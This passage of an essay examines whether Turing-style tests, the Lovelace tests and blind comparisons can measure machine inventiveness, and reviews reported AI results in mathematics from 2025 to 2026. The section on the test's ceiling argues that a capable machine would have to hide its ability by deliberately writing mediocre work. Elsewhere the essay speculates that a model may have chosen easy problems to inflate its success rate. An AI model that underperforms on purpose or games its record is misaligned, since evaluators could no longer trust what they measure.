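How strongly a pass points to general intelligence depends heavily on how well the alternative, a machine without general intelligence, would do on the test. ELIZA won 23 percent of its games, and a program that weak would win 42 or more out of 100 only about once in 50,000 tests. If ELIZA were the only alternative, a single pass would make general intelligence almost certain. But a pass would be no evidence if the alternative were the more charming small talker, which wins 64 percent of its games and so almost always passes.

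For a long adversarial test, the likelihoods have to be guesses. Suppose a machine with general intelligence passes only half the time, because it might be too honest or not humanlike enough, and one without it passes 2 percent of the time. The table also includes a machine that passes 99 percent of such tests with different judges. Passing that consistently is harder for either kind of machine, but especially for one that is weak in some field, because a judge will eventually find the weakness.

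| Result | Chance with general intelligence | Chance without it | If 5% before | If 20% before | If 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 100 five-minute games | 96% | 69% | 7% | 26% | 58% |
| Passes one long adversarial test | 50% | 2% | 57% | 86% | 96% |
| Passes 99% of long adversarial tests | 20% | 0.2% | 84% | 96% | 99% |

The chance that a machine without general intelligence would pass matters most and is the hardest to estimate. A lenient pass mark, such as the one in Metaculus' question about the long test, would raise that chance. If it were 10 percent instead of 2, one pass of the long test would raise a 20 percent probability of general intelligence to 56 percent instead of 86. Researchers could estimate the chance by having the same judges test machines with known weaknesses, such as a model that can't remember anything from more than ten minutes ago, and counting how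 often those machines pass.

A failure is less informative than a pass. Given the likelihoods in the table, failing one long adversarial test would lower the probability that a machine has general intelligence only from 20 percent to 11 percent, because half of all generally intelligent machines would fail it too.

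## What inventiveness is and whether conversation can test it

Many people master a subject without adding to it, so evidence of general intelligence is not necessarily evidence of inventiveness. A machine that reliably passed the Turing test would have to be inventive in the small ways that ordinary conversation requires, such as making a joke or an apt comparison. It would not have to write a great poem or prove a new theorem, because the human witness doesn't have to either.

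### New and valuable ideas

Most psychologists who define creativity require an idea to be both new and valuable to count as creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) reports that they call this "the standard definition".

Value here doesn't have to mean moral value, since an accountant can find a creative way to cheat investors. The philosopher Berys Gaut therefore requires only that a creative thing be good of its kind. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird drop the requirement of value altogether. They think an elaborate torture device could be creative even if it killed its victims too quickly to work as torture, provided that it was new and its maker arrived at it in the right way. A judge in a conversation test can't easily apply their definition, because the judge sees only what the witness types and not how the witness arrived at it. If the judge didn't require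 value, a machine could do well by putting words together at random.

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, adds that a creative idea is surprising, and she distinguishes two kinds of novelty. Suppose a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but it is new to the child, and Boden calls this psychological creativity. Almost everyone has ideas that are new to themselves. Historical creativity requires that nobody, as far as we know, has had the idea before, and very few people have valuable ideas that meet this requirement.

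With a language model, even the first kind is hard to establish. The girl's parents may know that she hasn't read *Macbeth*, but a model's training data probably includes it, along with a vast number of works the judge hasn't read. A judge struck by a comparison can't tell whether the model made it up or reproduced it from that data.

Boden also describes three ways of being creative. The simplest is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Another is to explore an existing style, as a street artist does when she draws new caricatures every day in the same way. The deepest is to change the rules of the style, so that people can have ideas that were previously impossible. Schoenberg did this when he dropped the rule that a piece of music must begin and end in the same key.

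In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), Boden says that AI can model all three kinds of creativity. A typed conversation is long enough to show the first two, for example in a one-line joke or a five-line limerick. The third, changing the rules of a style, usually takes much longer, as does persuading anyone that the change was good.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything". She thought it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If this is true of all computers, anything a computer seems to invent in conversation belongs to its programmers.

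Turing thought Lovelace had described the evidence of her time fairly, but that this evidence didn't show what later machines could do. He added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital computer can originate something, the Engine could have too, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program.

He then considered two variants of the objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that people can't be sure they do either, because their original work may have grown out of what they were taught or come from following well-known principles. The second was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him very often, usually because he had hurriedly worked out what to expect and made a mistake.

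The second reply is a weak defence of machine creativity, since someone who misjudges a voltage will be surprised by the reading even though nobody has invented anything. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), which presents the views of the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, also argues that surprising results are not necessarily creative. In a 1994 experiment, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds, hoping that they would learn to walk. Some of the best scorers instead grew tall and rigid and fell over. This was new and surprising, but useless to anyone who wanted a creature that walks.

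Turing's better argument was that there is merit in working out the consequences of known facts. People overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Euclid's axioms imply every theorem in his geometry, for example, but we still give credit to whoever finds a proof. Similarly, a program may determine everything a machine will do without anyone, including the programmer, knowing what that is.

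Modern systems make the objection harder to defend. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016, learned from 28.4 million moves by human professionals and then from about 100 million games against versions of itself. Its engineers did not choose its moves, some of which experts found unconventional and strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marta Halina argues that such systems can discover new and valuable solutions that nobody programmed into them.

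Part of Lovelace's objection remains as a question about whether a machine deserves credit for what it produces. Some philosophers hold that only an agent can be creative, so the process that forms a beautiful snowflake isn't, and they doubt that a computer program is an agent. They could accept that a machine produces excellent new theorems and still deny that it is creative, so no test of its output would settle the dispute. But inventiveness in the sense used here is an ability, which a machine could have regardless of who deserves the credit.

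### Matching an uninventive witness

A machine that reliably passes the Turing test isn't necessarily as inventive as humans are. The judge compares it with one particular person during one conversation, and people rarely invent anything new to history in a two-hour chat. A machine could therefore imitate such a person perfectly without inventing anything of that kind.

We can work out how much inventiveness the test would detect. Let h be the chance that the human witness produces a valuable idea that is new to history during the game, and let m be the machine's chance. Suppose that the judge always recognises such an idea and takes it as a sign of the human. If both witnesses produce one, or neither does, the judge guesses. If the two chances are independent, the formula is:

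win rate = 1/2 + (m − h)/2

An ordinary person's chance of inventing something new to history in a conversation might be one in a thousand, and is probably lower. A machine that never invents anything but is otherwise a perfect imitation would then win 49.95 percent of its games. In the equivalence test described earlier, with 1,780 games and a margin of five percentage points, it would pass about 99 percent of the time, just as a perfect imitation would. Even if people made such an invention in one conversation out of a hundred, the machine would still pass about 98 percent of the time.

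These numbers cover only ideas that are new to history. Ideas that are new to the speaker are far more common, and a judge would notice if a witness produced only stock phrases for two hours. So a reliable pass would be good evidence of some everyday creativity.

### Asking for a poem or a new idea

A defender of the test can reply that the judge can ask the witness to invent something, such as a joke, a story or a solution to a problem. In Turing's example, the interrogator asked for a sonnet and the witness declined, but the organisers could require every witness to try.

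Turing also showed how a judge could follow up such a request. Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt", and Turing replied by imagining an oral examination of a witness that has written one. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

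Questioning a witness about a line in its sonnet, as in Turing's example, is an excellent test of whether the witness understands the line but a poor test of originality. The line in the example is Shakespeare's, and a witness who had copied the whole sonnet could have defended it just as well.

The judge can make copying much less likely by asking for something odd. For example, the judge could pick five items at random from a list of 1,000 objects, jobs and places, and ask the witness to put them all in a story. There are more than eight trillion possible sets of five, and hardly any of them will match a story that the model has read. The witness may still borrow a plot, but it has to adapt the plot to fit the five items, which requires at least the combining kind of creativity.

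Such requests make the conversation a better test of creativity, but the standard is still whatever the human witness can do. If the witness writes a clumsy story, the machine can pass with a clumsy one too. To raise the standard, the organisers have to choose a more inventive witness and allow more time.

### An ordinary witness and a working mathematician

Suppose the human witness in a Turing test is an office worker who has two hours and may not refuse a request. The judge asks both witnesses for four lines of verse about a lost umbrella, a joke about a desk lamp, and a new way to stop colleagues from leaving dirty mugs in the sink. The office worker produces a rhyme that almost works, a weak joke, and a rota with small fines. The rota may be a new idea to the office worker, but other people have thought of it before.

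A machine that reliably passed this test would be about as inventive as ordinary people at short written tasks that they haven't prepared for. That would be an achievement far beyond ELIZA's. But the office worker might do much better with a month to think and a reason to care, so the test doesn't show whether the machine could match even this person's best work.

Now suppose a working mathematician replaces the office worker. The judge, also a mathematician, sends both witnesses an unanswered question in their field. A week later, they submit their work and answer questions about it for two hours. Assume the mathematician has a 20 percent chance of proving something new and worthwhile in that time. The table applies the same formula to both cases.

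| Human witness | Human's chance of a new result | Machine's chance | Machine's win rate | Within five points of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker, two hours | 0.1% | 0% | 49.95% | Yes |
| Office worker, two hours | 0.1% | 5% | 52.45% | Yes |
| Mathematician, one week | 20% | 0% | 40% | No |
| Mathematician, one week | 20% | 20% | 50% | Yes |
| Mathematician, one week | 20% | 90% | 85% | No |

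With the office worker, the test can't distinguish a machine that never invents anything from one that invents fifty times as often as the human. But a machine that never proves anything new fails when compared with the mathematician, because a machine's chance of proving something new has to be between 10 and 30 percent to stay within the margin. A reliable pass would be strong evidence that the machine is about as inventive as a working mathematician on questions of this kind. Mathematics suits such a test because a judge can check whether a proof is correct, although it may be harder to find out whether somebody has already published it.

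An experimenter would need about 194 games, or nearly four years of mathematicians' time, to have a good chance of detecting a win rate of 40 percent. The shorter equivalence test, at about 860 games, would take more than 16 years. Organisers could use easier questions, which the mathematician would answer more often, but these would require less invention. Harder questions would require more, but if the mathematician almost always failed, a machine could pass by failing too.

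The result also would not show that the machine could write a good novel, or even that it was inventive in other ways at mathematics. The judge supplies the question, but choosing a question worth answering is often a large part of a mathematician's achievement. A week is also too short to make most changes to the rules of a field, such as inventing non-Euclidean geometry.

### Why the test has a ceiling

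In the last row of the table, the machine is much better than the mathematician at proving new results. It wins 85 percent of games at first because judges assume that whoever found the proof is the human. Once judges learn the results of earlier games, they reverse their verdicts, and its win rate drops to 15 percent. The machine fails an equivalence test at both rates.

The machine Turing imagined had to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because perfect answers would have exposed it. A machine that could write twenty fine sonnets in a minute would likewise have to hide its inventiveness by slowly writing one mediocre sonnet. Judges who saw only that sonnet could not tell whether it was the machine's best work.

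A machine that passes may therefore be as inventive as the human witness or far more so. A more inventive witness raises the level of inventiveness the test can detect, but only up to that of the most inventive person who agrees to take part. The date of the first reliable pass won't show when AI surpasses human creativity, because a machine that had already done so would have to appear less creative than it was to pass.

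### The Lovelace tests

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) propose a direct test of creativity in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They complain that the structure of Turing's test encourages builders to trick judges. Their Lovelace Test doesn't require imitation. A machine passes if it produces something by a process it can repeat, and its designer can't explain how it did so.

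The condition about repeating the process excludes lucky accidents. *The Lovelace Test Responds*, a blog post about the test, quotes the example of a factory robot that malfunctions and attaches a spare tyre to a car's bumper. Designers happen to see this as the first step towards a new type of car, but the robot deserves no credit for the idea.

In *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, Riedl (2014) reports the criticism that no machine could ever pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build the machine could, given enough time, also explain what it produced. The criticism applies even to a machine that learns, because the designer could work out what data would have led to the result.

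Whether a language model passes depends on what counts as an explanation. If a general account of training and prediction is enough, every model fails. If the designer has to trace a particular sentence to its exact causes inside the network, current models might pass very easily, even with a dull sentence. The result could also change without any change in the machine, because the test measures what the designer can't explain rather than how new or valuable the output is. If researchers learned to explain one of the machine's poems next year, it would no longer pass, although the poem would be just as good.

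Riedl's version, Lovelace 2.0, drops the condition about explanation. An evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and a set of requirements. His example is a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy and the girl has to rescue the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the result is the chosen type of work and meets every requirement. A referee who knows the art form can veto requests that would be unrealistic for an average person.

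To compare machines, each evaluator starts with one requirement and adds another each time the machine succeeds, stopping at the first failure. The score is the average number of challenges passed. If three evaluators see a machine fail at the fourth, sixth and eleventh challenges, it has passed three, five and ten, for a score of 6. Riedl's published formula also counts the failed challenge, so it gives 7. This doesn't affect comparisons, because every machine gets the same extra point.

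Lovelace 2.0 has clear advantages over a Turing test. The machine doesn't have to pretend to be human, and a sceptical evaluator can choose requirements that it seems likely to fail. New Scientist's *How Creative Is Your Computer?* (2014) reports Riedl's view that the Turing test is too easy and that creativity should be the benchmark.

But his test also sets a low standard. Evaluators ignore quality, and the work doesn't have to be better than what an average unskilled person could make. A tedious story about the boy, the aliens and the cat would pass. Riedl also sets no score at which a machine counts as intelligent, and he admits that researchers may need a way to measure how hard different requirements are. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the test takes a lot of human work. The referee also brings back the ceiling by ruling out requests that an average person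 couldn't meet, so the test can't show that a machine is better than people. Lovelace 2.0 is therefore a good test of flexible amateur creativity, but it can't measure anything beyond that.

### Blind comparisons

Another method is to show judges works by people and machines without saying which is which. This keeps prejudice for or against machines from affecting their judgments, as long as they can't guess the source. But the result depends on what the judges have to decide. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) examines whether people can recognise AI-generated art and whether they think highly of it. People could recognise a work as AI-generated and still think highly of it.

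Asking judges which of two works a human made is a Turing test without the conversation. Some theorists have suggested that a computer that fools people this way is creative. But a machine can pass by matching a bad human painting with another bad painting. A machine that painted better than any human might fail because its work stood out.

Asking judges which work is better, or more original, avoids the ceiling. A machine whose poems judges prefer 90 percent of the time has done better than one whose poems they prefer half the time, and it gains nothing by hiding its skill. Of the methods described here, only this one could show a machine surpassing people. But the result would hold only for the judges and the people in the comparison, and beating amateur poets is much easier than beating the best published ones.

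How researchers choose the works matters just as much. Suppose each of a machine's poems has a 2 percent chance of being excellent. If someone generates 100 and picks the best, the chance that it is excellent rises to about 87 percent. The judges' verdict would then partly reflect the taste of whoever picked it. Boden describes a similar process in programs that evolve coloured images, where a person chooses the most attractive ones in each generation. A fair comparison would either let nobody choose or have the machine choose its own best work, as human artists do.

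Blind judges are also better at assessing value than novelty. Someone who reads one good poem can't tell whether the machine copied it from an obscure book or gives nearly the same poem to everyone who asks. To judge novelty, researchers have to search for earlier sources and compare many of the machine's works with each other.

Even then, judges may mistake familiarity for quality. Concertgoers in Schoenberg's time might well have preferred a pleasant waltz to his first pieces without a home key. A blind comparison is therefore more reliable for work within a known style than for work that changes the rules, because people may need years to decide whether the change was worthwhile.

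## How AI compares with human creativity

Whether AI is as creative as people depends on which people we mean. A machine could match the average person, match the best people in a field, or produce valuable new work faster than the whole field does. By late 2026, language models had matched the average person on some short written tasks. In mathematics, they had solved problems that leading experts had tried and failed to solve, and for a few weeks they may have solved well-known open problems faster than all human mathematicians combined. The evidence from other sciences was much weaker.

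Announcements of AI discoveries can mislead because they usually leave out the failures. Ten solved problems mean much more if a company tried twenty than if it tried four thousand. It also matters who chose the problems and who decided the answers were valuable, since a company can pick problems that suit its model.

### Word lists and metaphors

Psychologists often measure everyday creativity with divergent-thinking tasks, in which test-takers produce varied ideas instead of one right answer. In the Divergent Association Task, they try to name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program scores the list by how far apart the words are in meaning, which it estimates from how often they occur in similar contexts. For example, "fork" is much farther from "glacier" than from "spoon".

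*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 100,000 people on this task. GPT-4 scored above the human average, but the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any of the models, and the top tenth averaged higher still.

The comparison with the top tenth is slightly biased against the models, because some of those people scored that high partly by luck, while a model's score is an average over many attempts. The models were also old by the time the paper appeared. More fundamentally, the task doesn't measure value, so a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do well.

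The models' lists also resembled each other far more than people's did. GPT-4 included "microscope" in about 70 percent of its lists, while people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4 percent of theirs. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues found that models from different companies also give similar answers. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

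Similarity among a model's answers matters when someone wants many ideas. Suppose each answer to a problem has a 5 percent chance of being excellent. A hundred people who think independently have a 99.4 percent chance of producing at least one excellent answer. If a model's hundred answers amount to only two different ideas, its chance is just under 10 percent, even though each answer is as good on average as a person's. A model can therefore match the average person and still be much less inventive than a large group of average people.

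### Short fiction and trained writers

Researchers have compared AI with writers who are well above average. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and writers from graduate writing programmes to produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Expert and ordinary readers then compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them.

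When the models were given only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writers, while ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred its passages for both quality and closeness to the author's style.

This is good evidence that a model can beat trained writers at writing a few hundred words in a known style. But the researchers supplied the styles, and the award-winning authors who invented them did not compete. The study also doesn't show whether a model could sustain a plot for 300 pages or develop a style that other writers would want to copy.

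### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics gives clearer evidence of how AI compares with the best people, because experts can agree on whether a proof is correct even if they disagree about its importance. A computer can check each step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that most evidence of AI solving open problems comes from uncontrolled conditions, in which companies announce their successes but not their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom respond in *FrontierMath Erdős* with a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget. The problems come from Thomas Bloom's website, which catalogues the hundreds posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. In August 2026, Bloom chose 68 of the 652 that were still open, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones. He included only problems for which a human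 solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

Bloom admits that his choice of problems was personal. Seven of them concern the same kind of set, so one new insight might solve several at once. But he made the list before any of the models tried it, and no solutions existed for them to have learned.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access or human help, and had to submit a complete proof or disproof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

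Astra's true success rate under these conditions could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 10 percent, and its two successes against none for the other models could easily be luck. Further attempts suggest that the difference is real. Counting all its attempts, Astra solved one of the two problems six times out of six and the other four out of four, while each of the other models had failed at both.

With larger budgets, Astra solved three more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Most of the unsolved problems got two to five attempts each, and all 172 of those attempts failed. Repeating an attempt helped with some problems but not most.

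One of the three was Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns lists of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a list of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had reduced the largest number to about 22 percent of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like if the list is long enough. The disproof cost $405, so it doesn't count towards the official score.

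The 3 percent may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean is a large job in itself. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026, its ordinary written proof took 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the 18 pages could cite.

The list can also be used to measure progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the results, shows that 17 of the 68 very hard problems were solved within three months, by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a large OpenAI release that month. The count includes solutions from any source, with or without AI and with any budget, so it isn't a score for one model.

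### Problems that mathematicians had already solved

Solving a problem that defeated the experts doesn't prove that a machine is better than they are. Imagine 1,000 problems, of which mathematicians have solved 900. A machine that can solve 10 percent of problems of any kind will solve ten of the remaining 100, and each will be a historic result. But it will solve only 90 of the 900 that mathematicians have solved. To compare it with mathematicians, we also need to know how it does on problems that they can solve.

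The First Proof project tests AI's creativity in mathematics. Mathematicians contributed ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not published. Scientific American reports that they wanted questions that needed some originality, not just a mixture of standard techniques. In February 2026, people had a week to get answers from their AI models. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the models solved more than half of the questions, with varying amounts of human help.

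In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. As Adamczewski and Bloom describe, thirty expert referees reviewed the answers without knowing which system had written them, and seven of the ten questions received at least one passing answer. This resembles the week-long test against a working mathematician described earlier, except that the machine doesn't have to pretend to be human. However, the questions had short proofs, and the mathematicians had chosen them, so the round didn't test whether the models could find a question worth answering.

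These results suggest that by mid-2026 the best systems could do much of what a working mathematician does when given a precise question, and occasionally something no mathematician had managed. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that the British mathematician Timothy Gowers thinks AI went, in about a year, from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to close to that of an experienced mathematician, and then to that of a top researcher.

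### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of these problems and special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claimed some progress on 9 percent of them and full solutions to about 6 percent.

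OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this computing at $100 to $1,000. There were about 17 attempts for every full solution. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, similar to the roughly $10,000 that Astra's solutions cost in the Erdős benchmark.

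The most famous result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis is that certain solutions of an equation all lie exactly on the centre line of a vertical strip. Mathematicians had ruled out solutions only in a sliver of the strip, and that sliver keeps getting thinner. The model's proof ruled out an eighth of the strip on each side. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics. The result did not come from the standard three-hour procedure, so it probably cost much more than the others.

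Checking the manuscripts has been slower than producing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI repaired 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Leech and colleagues point out that such repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

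About 156 of the main results, or 42 percent, have proofs in Lean. That is 4 percent of the problems OpenAI tried. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the 42 percent figure at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but he expects some without Lean proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones.

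A Lean proof establishes that the formal statement is true. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, a mathematician still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. The match is easy to check for the result on the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Other results are less certain. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has solutions in fractions, relies on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. If each of the three arguments had an independent 90 percent chance of being right, the conclusion would have only a 73 percent chance of being properly proved.

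Experts also disagree about the quality of the writing. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

It isn't clear who chose some of the problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, because they were so specialised or because the answers contradicted what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. If so, the success rate would be less impressive, since the model could have picked questions it was likely to answer. But the model would also have found new questions worth asking, which none of the tests described so far requires.

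Critics such as Sutherland also argue that OpenAI should publish the thousands of problems that its model couldn't solve. Critics had made the same complaint about ten results that OpenAI announced in August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown admitted to failed attempts on other major problems, but the company didn't disclose how many. The October release was better in this respect because it at least gave a total.

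More claims followed in November. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge said he had used Anthropic's models to prove a more general form of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. According to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, OpenAI then announced an answer to an almost sixty-year-old question, the exact theoretical limit on how efficiently computers can multiply matrices. Mathematicians may need years to understand these proofs fully, even if the Lean code is sound.

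### Results outside mathematics

Other sciences have nothing that checks answers as quickly and reliably as Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a research group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, the group had already chosen the question and done part of the work. Claude may still have added something new, but we can't credit it with the discovery unless we know what it contributed beyond the group's findings.

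Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by using research questions from unpublished AI papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two projects, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

Two projects are too few to give a success rate, and authors who have spent months on a question may be hard to please. The result still suggests why AI is further ahead in mathematics. Lean can immediately check whether a model's proof works, so the model can keep trying until it succeeds. An AI researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running and whether the results mean anything, and no program can reliably make those judgments.

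The table compares the four cases in which we know at least roughly how many attempts failed.

| Case | Who chose the problems | Who judged the answers | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom, before the test | Lean | 66 of GPT-6 Astra's 68 attempts within the budget |
| First Proof, second round | Mathematicians who had solved them | Thirty expert referees | No passing answer to 3 of 10 questions |
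| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI, or perhaps partly the model | Lean for 42 percent, and otherwise readers after publication | About 3,600 of 4,000 problems |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of unpublished papers | The same authors | Both projects |

### Outpacing a whole field

A machine outpaces a field if it produces valuable new work faster than everyone in the field combined. Mathematicians publish tens of thousands of papers a year, but few of these settle a well-known open problem. A release with more than 200 claimed full solutions could therefore exceed the whole profession's yearly total of such results, even if many prove wrong or unimportant. Leech and colleagues ask whether 6 October was the biggest single day in the history of mathematics, which is a reasonable question if we measure by the number of problems solved.

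But mathematicians do more than solve listed problems. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to come up with the crucial intermediate statements in his work than to prove them. Their benchmark gives no credit for this, because it supplies every question in advance.

Solving problems faster is also less useful if nobody can understand the results. In the open letter *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, more than two dozen Fields Medal winners warned that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is more enthusiastic. He has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the "clever new ideas" in the 372 results once they understood them. If proofs arrive faster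 than mathematicians can read them, mathematics may not advance any faster than before, at least until AI systems can also explain the ideas or use them without human help.

The claim that AI has outpaced mathematicians is plausible for solving known problems but unproven for mathematics as a whole, and there is no good evidence that AI has outpaced researchers in any other science. Nobody has yet done either of two tests that could settle the question. One is to wait five years and count how often later work depends on each result. In the other, specialists would take a random sample of the year's results by people and machines, rewritten in the same style to hide their source, and rank them by value. If most of the top results came from AI, it would have outpaced the field.

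### Whether the best imitators are also the best inventors

GPT-4.5 has the highest win rate of any model in Jones and Bergen's three-party tests, but it was poor at mathematics even by the standards of early 2025. OpenAI reported at launch that it scored about 37 percent on AIME, a competition for strong American secondary-school students. A smaller OpenAI model of the time, o3-mini, scored 87 percent. A good student can solve AIME problems in minutes, so a model that fails most of them is unlikely to solve one that mathematicians have been stuck on for decades.

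GPT-5, which won 59 percent of its fifteen-minute games, was more capable at research. Willison (2025) quotes Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, who said it helped him with a proof after several wrong attempts. Aaronson thought it almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper that was correct and good. The more powerful GPT-5 Pro set a record on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a set of research-level problems, by solving 13 percent. But when mathematicians in Luxembourg asked GPT-5 to extend a known theorem, it made critical errors and needed constant correction, according to Slashdot's *Mathematicians Find GPT-5 Makes Critical Errors in Original Proof Generation*.

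| Model | Win rate in a three-party test | Results in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73%, five minutes | About 37% on a secondary-school competition |
| GPT-5 | 59%, fifteen minutes | Helped an expert with a proof, but made critical errors elsewhere |
| Claude Fable 5 | None published | Credited with disproving the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, but solved 0 of 68 Erdős problems |
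| GPT-6 Astra | None published | Solved 2 of 68 Erdős problems within the budget, and 5 in all |
| OpenAI's unreleased model | None published | Claimed progress on 372 problems |

GPT-4.5 shows that a model can be excellent at imitating people in short conversations without being very inventive. We don't know whether a highly inventive model such as Astra would be bad at imitation, because none of the models now credited with major discoveries has a published Turing test result.

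A model's ability to prove theorems and its ability to seem human may develop separately. A developer can improve a model's proofs by training it on problems whose answers a computer can check, but this gives it no practice in seeming human. Similarly, a persona prompt that makes a model seem more human is unlikely to help it prove a theorem. A few hundred Turing test games with Astra, half with a persona prompt and half with a plain one, would show whether a model that is much better at mathematics is also better at imitating people.

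Claude Fable 5's results also show why a single discovery is a poor measure of inventiveness. Alpöge said in July 2026 that he had used it to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about when a mathematical transformation can be reversed. About six weeks later, Epoch AI published benchmark results in which the same model solved none of the 68 Erdős problems. Alpöge may have guided the model well, found a problem that suited it, or made many attempts he didn't report.

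### Whether models only recombine old ideas

In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Aaronson wrote that many of his colleagues were confident that language models would never reach the heights of human creativity, arguing that models only put old ideas into a "statistical blender" and don't generate fundamentally new ones. Aaronson said he didn't know whether they were right.

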